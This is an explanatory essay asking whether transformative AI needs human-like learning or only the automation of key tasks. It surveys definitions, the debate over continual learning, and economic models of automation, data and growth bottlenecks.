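# Does transformative AI require human-like generality, or only the automation of key tasks?

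## The question and the terms it depends on

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet, and researchers disagree about what kind of system could. Some expect AI built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to transform society by automating enough of the right tasks, even if it never learns the way people do. Others think at least one human trait is necessary, such as the ability to learn a skill from a few examples or to improve on the job. They think a system without that trait could automate a great many tasks and still not transform society.

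This disagreement is partly factual and partly about definitions. People often use "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably, but the first term refers to AI's effect on society and the second to its capabilities.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a definition that later work builds on, writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The rough version is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A more detailed version lists three kinds of AI, any one of which would count:

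- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

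Karnofsky thought that anything on this list would quite likely satisfy the rough version, though neither version strictly implies the other. Neither depends on how the system works inside. The system need not be conscious, and it may lack many human abilities. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), likes the concept because it leaves room for an AI that is superb at research and useless at most other jobs. Todd adds that the definition has a drawback, which is that it doesn't help predict which systems will be transformative.

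The word "transformative" is also used broadly. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found consultancies, think tanks and the White House applying it to changes already under way. They proposed three levels of transformative change, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has.

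| Level | Change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

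Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is the bottom row of this table. Open Philanthropy later published a note solely to stress how large a change it meant. The dispute over human-like generality is also about that row, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI that already existed could reach the narrow level through mass surveillance or armed drone swarms.

They allowed that the radical level could be reached either through many separate services that together perform the majority of economically relevant tasks or through a single human-level intelligence. They also observed that past changes of this size seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than from any single one. This lends some support to the idea that a collection of narrower systems could be enough. The support is limited, though, because in both revolutions the people using the tools supplied the general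 intelligence the tools lacked.

### Artificial general intelligence

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) set a level of ability, usually that of humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides these into ten abilities that psychologists test in people, including reasoning, working memory and storing long-term memories. It deliberately leaves out physical skills and does not present the measure as a direct predictor of automation.

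Other definitions use different criteria. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the evaluation organisation METR quotes in a history of the term, requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A Google DeepMind scheme from 2023 grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to nearly all such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how quickly systems adapt to new tasks.

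These differences matter more than they used to because AI's abilities are "jagged", very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Years could therefore pass between AI meeting one definition and meeting another. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that if AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

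Either AGI or transformative AI could therefore exist without the other. AI could be transformative without being AGI if it became better than people in a few very important domains. Karnofsky's example is a system that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, but remains poor at much else.

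AGI could also arrive without causing a transformation, at least for a long time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that past general-purpose technologies took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise before they saw much benefit. Even an AI that knew enough to do a medical researcher's work could not do the job if society did not let it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes a state of the world rather than a property of the machine, so nobody could establish that a machine meets it by testing the machine in a laboratory.

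### A process for automating science

The best-known proposal for a transformative system that is not an AGI also comes from Karnofsky. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky deliberately uses the word "process" because PASTA may be a single system or a collection of systems working together, and says explicitly that something narrower than AGI would be enough.

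A collection of this kind could develop piecemeal. Developers might train one AI to write papers, another to design equipment and a third to judge whether a paper contains errors, then train "manager" AIs to allocate the work. Each would have its own customers and its own incentives for improvement. For a long time they would complement human scientists, and the supply of human minds would still limit the pace of innovation. That limit would disappear once some set of these AIs could do everything in research that used to need a person. AI could then help to produce more and better AI, which would produce further ideas.

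PASTA is thus limited to research but must be able to do all of it. Research consists largely of new problems, and Karnofsky's own sketch includes AIs that learn a science from textbooks and brainstorm their way to a breakthrough as a person would. If research requires that kind of learning, then PASTA requires a good part of human-like generality, and calling it "narrower than AGI" leaves much of the question open.

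### Language-model agents and brain-like AGI

To build a language-model agent, developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Next they have it attempt tasks and adjust the weights so that successful kinds of attempt become more frequent, a method called reinforcement learning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this training, for OpenAI's o3 model, extended to searching the web and using other tools while reasoning. The developers then fix the weights and release the agent, which works through tasks of many steps using its tools and its context, the text available to it at the time. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AI with learning algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain. It would keep changing its own weights as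 it worked, so a month on a job would leave it better at the job. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks language models lack something essential, has written a series about the dangers of brain-like AGI that opens with *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*.

### Human-like generality

Human-like generality is the ability to enter an unfamiliar domain and become competent in it from little experience. Good performance across many tasks does not prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an agent that is mediocre at chess but can use the internet. When asked to play, it downloads a chess program and beats everyone, without getting any better at chess itself. The ability has several parts, and a machine could have some without the others.

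Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs. A child who has seen a single picture of a giraffe can usually recognise one at the zoo. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, began with random moves and needed a very large number of games. But Karnofsky notes that an AI might need huge amounts of trial and error to acquire a generic ability, such as learning from textbooks, and then learn particular subjects as efficiently as a person does.

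Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained in use. A receptionist who learns in the first week that a client hates email still knows it six months later, along with many other things nobody wrote down. Language models do not ordinarily learn this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and its conversations do not change its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of "amnesia" and think it would severely limit even a system that scored 90% overall on their scale.

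Researchers disagree about what would count as solving continual learning. According to Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field now treats the problem largely as one of managing context, which means choosing which notes and records to give the model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that written memories and longer contexts will make this approach quite useful in 2026 and 2027. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), calls learning "real" only if it changes the model's weights, and compares a stack of notes to a library of unread mathematics textbooks. Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted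 a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues still described it as the next question for the field.

Transfer means applying what one has learned to a new domain. Someone who has managed a shoe shop can take over a café and be useful within days, because dealing with suppliers and unhappy customers is much the same in both.

Finally, embodiment means having a body and being able to use it, for example to make a sandwich in a stranger's kitchen. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers held that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* replies that a definition without physical tasks such as walking is not general at all. How much this disagreement matters in practice depends on what one wants to automate.

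### The economy and AI research

Key tasks are those whose automation would by itself bring about a transformation, if any such set exists. The two main candidates, which writers often merge, are a broad range of paid work and the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI" for systems that perform almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI" for systems that carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They list both separately from AGI and note that such systems may arrive before or after it.

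The claim about the economy covers thousands of occupations, many of them physical and many subject to licensing or other law. AI research is a single field, done mostly on computers by companies with strong reasons to automate it. It may also be possible to automate without deep continual learning. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one respondent argued that current methods might be enough, because machine learning already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful, because AI already does a good deal of AI research, yet computing costs, slow data collection and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas still hold progress back.

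Todd thinks AI research could be automated before most other jobs, gave this about a 25% chance before 2029, and expects that fully general AI could follow soon afterwards. If that is right, a system without human-like generality could start the process by building a successor that has it, but the successor would be the system that carries out the transformation.

### Tasks, jobs and two kinds of use

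A task is a piece of work with a result someone can check, and a job is a set of tasks together with responsibility for the whole. A paralegal, for example, searches for precedents, drafts documents, calls the court and notices when a client's story has changed. An AI that drafts the documents has taken over one task, but the paralegal's job remains and may include more time for the other tasks.

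Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation means that it helps a person do it. The same software can do both. If it writes drafts for a paralegal, it automates the drafting and augments the paralegal. The number of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to the number of automated jobs, particularly where one essential task that still needs a person (a "weak link") limits the output of all the others. Todd suggests counting AI research as automated once switching off the AI would slow progress more than dismissing all the human researchers would.

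### What each side should expect to see

If automating key tasks is enough for AI to be transformative, its effects should grow while its abilities stay uneven. Agents would complete longer and more valuable tasks, and research would speed up wherever they did most of the work, even if they still failed at things a child can do. Todd reports that Toner expects AI to remain very jagged long into a period of transformation.

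If transformative AI requires human-like generality, then until AI has it, test scores should keep rising without a matching shift of work from people to machines. Developers would have to train their systems for each new domain with fresh data and practice, and agents would struggle with work that was long, unfamiliar or badly documented. Once a machine could learn as people do, firms should adopt it quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, using a comparison from Byrnes. Skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so AI with the same abilities would too, and slow adoption is therefore a sign that abilities are missing. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress, but that doesn't settle whether the inference is sound.

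Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption in either case, since they attribute it to institutions. Low use across the economy could therefore result from either missing abilities or institutions. Software firms and AI companies provide better evidence because they face few barriers to adoption. If agents in those firms can do the tasks but managers still cannot hand over the jobs, missing abilities are the more likely cause. If managers there do hand over the jobs while hospitals and courts carry on as before, the institutional explanation becomes more likely.

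## Arguments for and against the sufficiency of key tasks

In a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI might come to do almost everything without any single system being general. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", meaning a large collection of specialised systems. One might translate, another design circuits and another check the designs. Some would build and test new services, so the collection could grow as new needs arose. Drexler thought that people confuse learning with competence because humans have to learn in order to become competent. It doesn't matter to a patient how quickly a surgeon learned, as long as the surgeon is good at surgery. AI services could likewise learn during development and then just do their tasks.

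The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a nearer-term version of the argument in 2025. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) quotes Bricken as saying that office work should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalls completely and the models stay uneven, because the work is very valuable and data on it is fairly easy to collect.

Set out in full, the case for sufficiency has four premises:

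1. A transformation depends on certain work getting done cheaply and on a large scale, whether one system does it or thousands do.
2. Present training methods can make an AI good at any of this work, given enough examples or enough practice with results that someone can check.
3. Developers can collect the examples, or build the practice environments, for less than the work is worth.
4. Once one copy of a model has a skill, every copy can have it at almost no extra cost.

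If all four are true, AI could transform society while learning much less efficiently than people do. In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the last of these "learn once deploy many" and expected developers to use it, along with a lot of computing power, to make up for poor sample efficiency. On this view, AI would probably take over all of AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

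### What it costs to train for one job

Even if an AI learns slowly, copying it can spread the cost of its training over many workers' jobs. Suppose that training an AI for a particular job costs $10 million, that the job pays $60,000 a year, and that running the AI costs nothing. If 100,000 people do that same job, the training costs $100 per worker, but if only 50 do, it costs $200,000 per worker, more than three years' pay.

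If the job changes every month and each change requires training from scratch, the annual cost rises to $120 million.

| Identical posts | Yearly cost per post if the job stays the same | Yearly cost per post if the job changes every month |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | $1,200 |
| 2,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 | $200,000 | $2.4 million |

The AI pays for itself within a year at about 170 posts if the job is stable, but it needs 2,000 posts to break even if the job changes monthly.

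People also have to relearn the job when it changes. If each worker needs two days at $240 a day, one change costs $24,000 in an occupation with 50 workers and $48 million in one with 100,000. In the larger occupation, retraining the AI is therefore cheaper than retraining the people, even though each person learns far more efficiently than the AI.

The result depends on how much training carries over from one month to the next and on how long training takes. If nine-tenths of the training still applies, each update might cost $1 million, and 200 posts would cover a year of updates. If training takes six weeks, the AI is out of date before it starts work, however many identical posts there are.

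Job titles probably make jobs look more alike than they are. Two bookkeepers may use different software, deal with different suppliers and work for owners with different ideas about what counts as a business expense. Where most real work belongs in the table depends on how much those differences matter.

### A model of automation driven by data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. The modeled economy has many tasks, and people are equally productive at all of them. An AI's productivity at a task is f × D^η, where D is the data accumulated on the task, f is how well the task lends itself to learning from data, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the benefit of extra data tails off faster. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Doing the task adds to D either way, so work that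 people do today helps automate the same work later.

The model assumes that AI is less sample-efficient than humans, so machines outperform people only when data is plentiful. The economy still approaches full automation under a wide range of conditions. It does so whenever the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is no greater than 1/η. The simulations set η to 0.2, so the threshold is 5. This range includes every case where tasks are complements (σ below 1) and many where they are fairly good substitutes.

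When tasks are complements, cheap machine output in some tasks makes output from the others scarce, so the economy puts more effort into those. That work produces the data later used to automate them. Labour "trains its own replacement", and wages eventually stop growing. If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, capital flows instead to tasks that already have plenty of data. People then keep some of the work permanently, and their wages rise without limit.

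In the long run, progress toward full automation is slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so the human share halves each time t grows sixteenfold. The early stages can be much faster because they rely mostly on existing data. In one simulation, automation rises quickly and then slows once machines do about 95% of tasks.

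These speeds assume a fixed stock of capital, including computing hardware. In a simplified version of the model where all tasks are alike, Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow and find that output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result shows how strongly data and capital reinforce each other in the model.

The model represents transfer by letting data from one task help with another. If such spillovers connect every task to every other, even through a long chain, full automation follows for any values of σ and η. Spillovers advance automation but don't change its long-run pace. Strong spillovers within one group of tasks, such as software, can delay automation elsewhere, because the group becomes so productive that capital stays there.

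The model supports sufficiency, at least in the long run, but this conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Under these assumptions, AI productivity rises without limit as data grows, so every task can be learned from data. Data also never goes out of date, firms share all of it freely, and the list of tasks doesn't change. A job that changes every month violates at least one of these assumptions.

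### A model in which novelty limits automation

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model around the work that an agent has no data for. A project consists of E small decisions. A fraction of them, ν, are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person in charge would want. That person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct the errors and divide the project into pieces that the agent can handle. Total human effort is

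H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up. Better agents make the bracket smaller. But a project that is twice as long still takes twice the human effort, unless all four terms fall to zero.

Liang simulated projects with different shares of novel decisions, counting the effort of specifying one novel decision as one unit. When 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision, while a more capable agent that catches most of its own mistakes requires 0.36. Small error rates also add up over long projects. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so less than 1% of the time.

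Liang acknowledges that the proportionality comes from the assumptions. The simulations illustrate the model rather than test it. Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent learns nothing during a project. If the novel share were instead inversely proportional to the time already spent, the effort of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of the project's length. Continual learning therefore matters to the debate because it would change how human effort grows with the size of a project, while ordinary improvements only reduce the effort per unit of work.

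Automatic checking is of limited help because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted. In Liang's example, a person tells an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person discovers an objection they hadn't thought to mention only when the agent proposes an app that is legally doubtful or one that will collapse after six months.

However, Liang's model is often compatible with a transformation. If 90% of scientific work were routine and AI did it instantly, science would go ten times as fast. Liang considers this consistent with Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. People would still make the novel decisions, but the change could be as large as the Industrial Revolution.

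### Byrnes and the missing ability

Byrnes doubts that more data would be enough, because language models may be unable to do some essential work at all. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, described this as a belief that the models would "plateau", and in June 2026 added a note regretting the word. Each new version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the one before, but chess engines still aren't going to take over the world. Language models might similarly keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others, and if the others are important enough, the models will never be transformative.

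In this form, the argument is consistent with test scores rising indefinitely, so it is hard to test unless someone specifies the missing ability in advance. Byrnes has chosen not to publish the full case, partly from concern that a correct account would help people build dangerous AI sooner. Readers therefore have to judge the argument largely by the examples Byrnes does give.

Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. He says that when people who expect language models to reach AGI are asked how an AI would do this, they describe a research project. Developers would train a model on emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade that way. Such a project may be slow or expensive, and it may be impossible if the right data doesn't exist. One respondent saw no important difference, because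 in both cases some process produces an AI that can do the job. Byrnes agreed that there would be little difference if such projects were always quick, cheap and possible, which makes this disagreement very similar to the cost example above.

The other test is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. Byrnes argues that today's systems can do parts of this but need people to step in repeatedly, assign tasks and keep the project on course. A critic replied that models a few generations from now might well run companies, and that AGI shouldn't require this anyway. Very few people could pass this test, so failing it is little evidence that AI can't do ordinary work. The test is more relevant to whether AI could sustain a long research or business project without supervision.

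Byrnes also doubts that models can learn by writing things down for themselves. A language model produces text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and for each token it runs its context through a fixed number of layers of computation. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text without any linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context, would fail at hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and the model would have to work through the whole sequence of ideas again for every token. Its own notes would help no more than the textbooks, because they would only add more text to the context.

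One respondent argued that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, letting later steps start from a digested version of the idea, and that it could be trained with reinforcement learning to do this well. Byrnes answered that no explanation, however good, could fit so many dependent steps into so few layers. Another respondent shared the doubts about context but had found that relying on those doubts led to worse predictions about AI. They leaned towards thinking that occasional further training on a model's own reasoning would be enough.

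Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Even if the prediction is right, it counts only against learning from context alone. Automating key tasks could still be sufficient if developers updated the weights often enough. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commenting on Patel's essay, described such a transition, in which developers train models further every week, and eventually every day, on data from real work.

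### Generalisation and learning on the job

Chollet's objection, made in 2019, is that developers with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill at a given task, so its skill reveals little about how it would handle a task it hadn't encountered. Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Liang reports that Sutskever considers this a solvable research problem. Someone who thinks automating key tasks is sufficient can accept both points and reply that training systems in one skill at a time is fine, provided it costs little enough.

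Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast argued that automating key tasks wouldn't be enough for most office work. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. The models improved within a session when corrected, but lost the improvement when the session ended. Human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and their own mistakes. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next.

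Patel therefore expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped, no matter how much data companies collected. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach AI models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this effort made little sense if AI that could learn like a human was close.

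Greenblatt replied to the June essay that some extra training would probably have solved the podcast tasks, but that no company had yet made such training into an easy-to-use product. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree that were shrinking. Patel's experience and Greenblatt's reply could both be right, because very few jobs are identical to the podcast one, and training that works might still not be worth doing for so few.

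Patel changed position in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason was that AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, despite showing little ability to pose deep questions or open new fields. Patel argues that this problem-solving ability is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and they can find out by running it.

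In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks that most jobs require human-like learning, but now expects narrow systems to develop it. Patel has not concluded that the models have learned to learn, and describes GPT-6 as still a narrow intelligence that "can't be my video editor". But research on learning methods tends to have general effects. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else.

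One objection is that somebody has to define what counts as progress. Cindy Wu says that turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game measure would at least reward the ability in dispute, but a system without that ability might not be able to find the research ideas needed to raise the score. Byrnes expects language models to help invent the next paradigm only in the way good software tools do.

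Other forecasters are more cautious than Patel. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### Deployment without a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both sides about what matters. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property because, in their view, no level of capability leads to sudden effects across the economy.

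Like proponents of sufficiency, they think society will probably feel transformative effects long before AI is fully human-like, because AI's abilities are so uneven. But they expect this to take decades. A model's abilities may be general, yet companies have to make it useful one field at a time. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to others that it can't yet do. Faster growth would also require removing legal and institutional obstacles. They point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% and was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

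This is a good reason to doubt that automating office tasks would transform the economy within five years, even if Bricken was right about the data. It applies less to research inside AI companies, where barriers to adoption are low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and they want early warning systems for it.

### New work and the time needed to train for it

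Much of the disagreement is about whether new work arises faster than developers can train AI to do it. Suppose that 5% of all work each year is new and replaces older work, and that it takes two years to train AI for it. People would then do about 10% of the work at any time, although they would not keep any one task for long. If training took six months, they would do about 2.5%.

Farboodi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they consider an economy whose tasks change. The outcome depends on how fast new tasks appear and how much existing data helps with them. If new tasks appear slowly, AI has had time to learn similar ones and can take them on almost at once. If they appear quickly, even the most similar existing tasks are recent and have produced little data. People then do the new work first, which produces the data later used to automate it.

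AI research is unusual because its problems are nearly always new but many of its tests of success stay the same. A model can try a thousand unfamiliar ideas and measure each by how well the resulting system predicts text. A restaurant owner gets far fewer attempts and may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right. Present methods may therefore be enough for much of AI research but not for many ordinary businesses.

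Even if people did only 10% of the work, they could still limit economic growth. The economy can grow almost as fast as it would under full automation if that 10% is easy to do without, but if the rest of production depends on it, the speed at which people work will limit growth.

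## Growth models when some tasks stay human

Economists use a production function to calculate how much a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest of the economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti of Stanford write it as

Y = Z × (∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is total output, and Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. The model places all tasks along a line from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.1 holds 10% of them, and the sign ∫ adds up their contributions. αᵢ is the weight, or importance, of task i. Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better products, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

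When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as the economy gets more of that task. The term for an unlimited task is zero, and scarce tasks dominate the sum. If some group of tasks is missing entirely, no amount of other tasks can make up for it.

With σ at 0.5, total output behaves like a driver's average speed over a route. Even if the driver could cover 90% of the distance instantly, driving the rest at the old speed would take a tenth of the original time, so the average speed could rise no more than tenfold.

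### The ceiling on output

Suppose that all tasks are equally important, that L workers are spread evenly over them and are equally good at all of them, and that Z is 1. Output is then L. Now machines make a share β of the tasks free and unlimited. The terms for those tasks drop out of the sum. The workers move to the remaining share, 1−β, where there are now L/(1−β) of them per task. Output becomes

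Y = [(1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output therefore rises by a factor of at most (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)). If the workers can't move, each remaining task still has its old number of workers, and the factor is only (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
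|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

A finite ceiling rules out endless explosive growth unless people keep getting more productive without limit, but it still allows a transformation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts the growth of American income per person at about 2% a year for 150 years, or roughly a twentyfold rise. With 90% of tasks free and workers able to move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling is higher than that even at σ = 0.3. If the workers can't move, output rises by a factor of only 2.7, about what 50 years of ordinary growth would bring. So whether automating most tasks would be enough for a transformation depends a good deal on whether displaced workers can become productive in the remaining tasks, such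 as an accountant retraining as an electrician.

Getting near the ceiling also takes an enormous amount of machine output. Suppose again that σ = 0.5, with 90% of tasks automated and all the workers in the other 10%. If machines do only as much of each automated task as people used to, total output rises by about 10%. If they do ten times as much, total output reaches 10 times its old level. At a hundred times as much, it reaches 53 times, and at a thousand times as much, 92 times, still below the ceiling of 100. The formula also leaves out the cost of the chips, energy and materials the machines need.

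We also can't tell from the ceiling how fast growth would be. A hundredfold rise over 30 years would mean growth of about 17% a year, but over two centuries it would mean about 2.3%, hardly more than usual.

### From O-rings to bottlenecks

The idea that one poor component can spoil a whole product goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which he used to explain differences in economic development. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the name comes from the rubber seals that leaked in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Making the rest of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it. Later growth models apply the idea to quantities as well, so that a task limits output when too little of it is done or when it is done badly.

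Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over a growing share of the tasks involved in producing goods and ideas. Growth could explode if AI took over all of these tasks. Otherwise, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, the sectors that are hard to improve would keep growth bounded. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards whatever is slowest to get cheaper. For example, a society with nearly free software and expensive nursing ends up spending much of its income on nursing.

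In their model, the productivity of machines and people at each task stayed constant, and the pace of automation came from outside the model. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu added machines that improve. They found that growth could be steady even with automation far from complete, because two effects on capital's share of income can cancel out. Automating more tasks raises the share, while better machines lower it by making what they produce cheaper. Jones and Tonetti began by measuring how much automation had contributed to past growth across the economy, which neither of these papers had done.

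### Measuring past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm can use a machine or a worker for any task and picks whichever is cheaper. It therefore automates a task when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at the moment it switches. It gains later because the machine keeps improving, whereas a worker doing the same task would have improved very little.

This lets them split up the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain:

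productivity growth = improvement in people and other sources + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people).

Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people and other sources together contributed at most −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. On these estimates, nearly all of the growth comes from machines. The human contribution excludes rising education because the official statistics already remove it.

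They also calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. About 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the improvements would have been confined to tasks whose output was no longer scarce. In this account, growth comes mainly from machines spreading to more tasks, and much less from their getting better at a fixed set. Either a single general system or a growing collection of specialised ones could spread in this way.

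These figures depend on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, the tasks firms are about to automate use at least as much labour as the tasks that stay human. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at inverting matrices, so a firm that starts with calculation is automating a task that is costly to do with human labour. The assumption is reasonable, though they haven't tested it. If firms instead began with tasks that used little labour, automation would explain less of past growth.

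They also needed to know when firms had automated each task. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on every industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated what percentage of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and they averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

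Labour still received 58% of income in 2023, although people did only 19% of the listed tasks. This is what one would expect if most pay goes to scarce tasks. But the list leaves out work that didn't exist in 1950, so people may have been doing more than 19% of all tasks.

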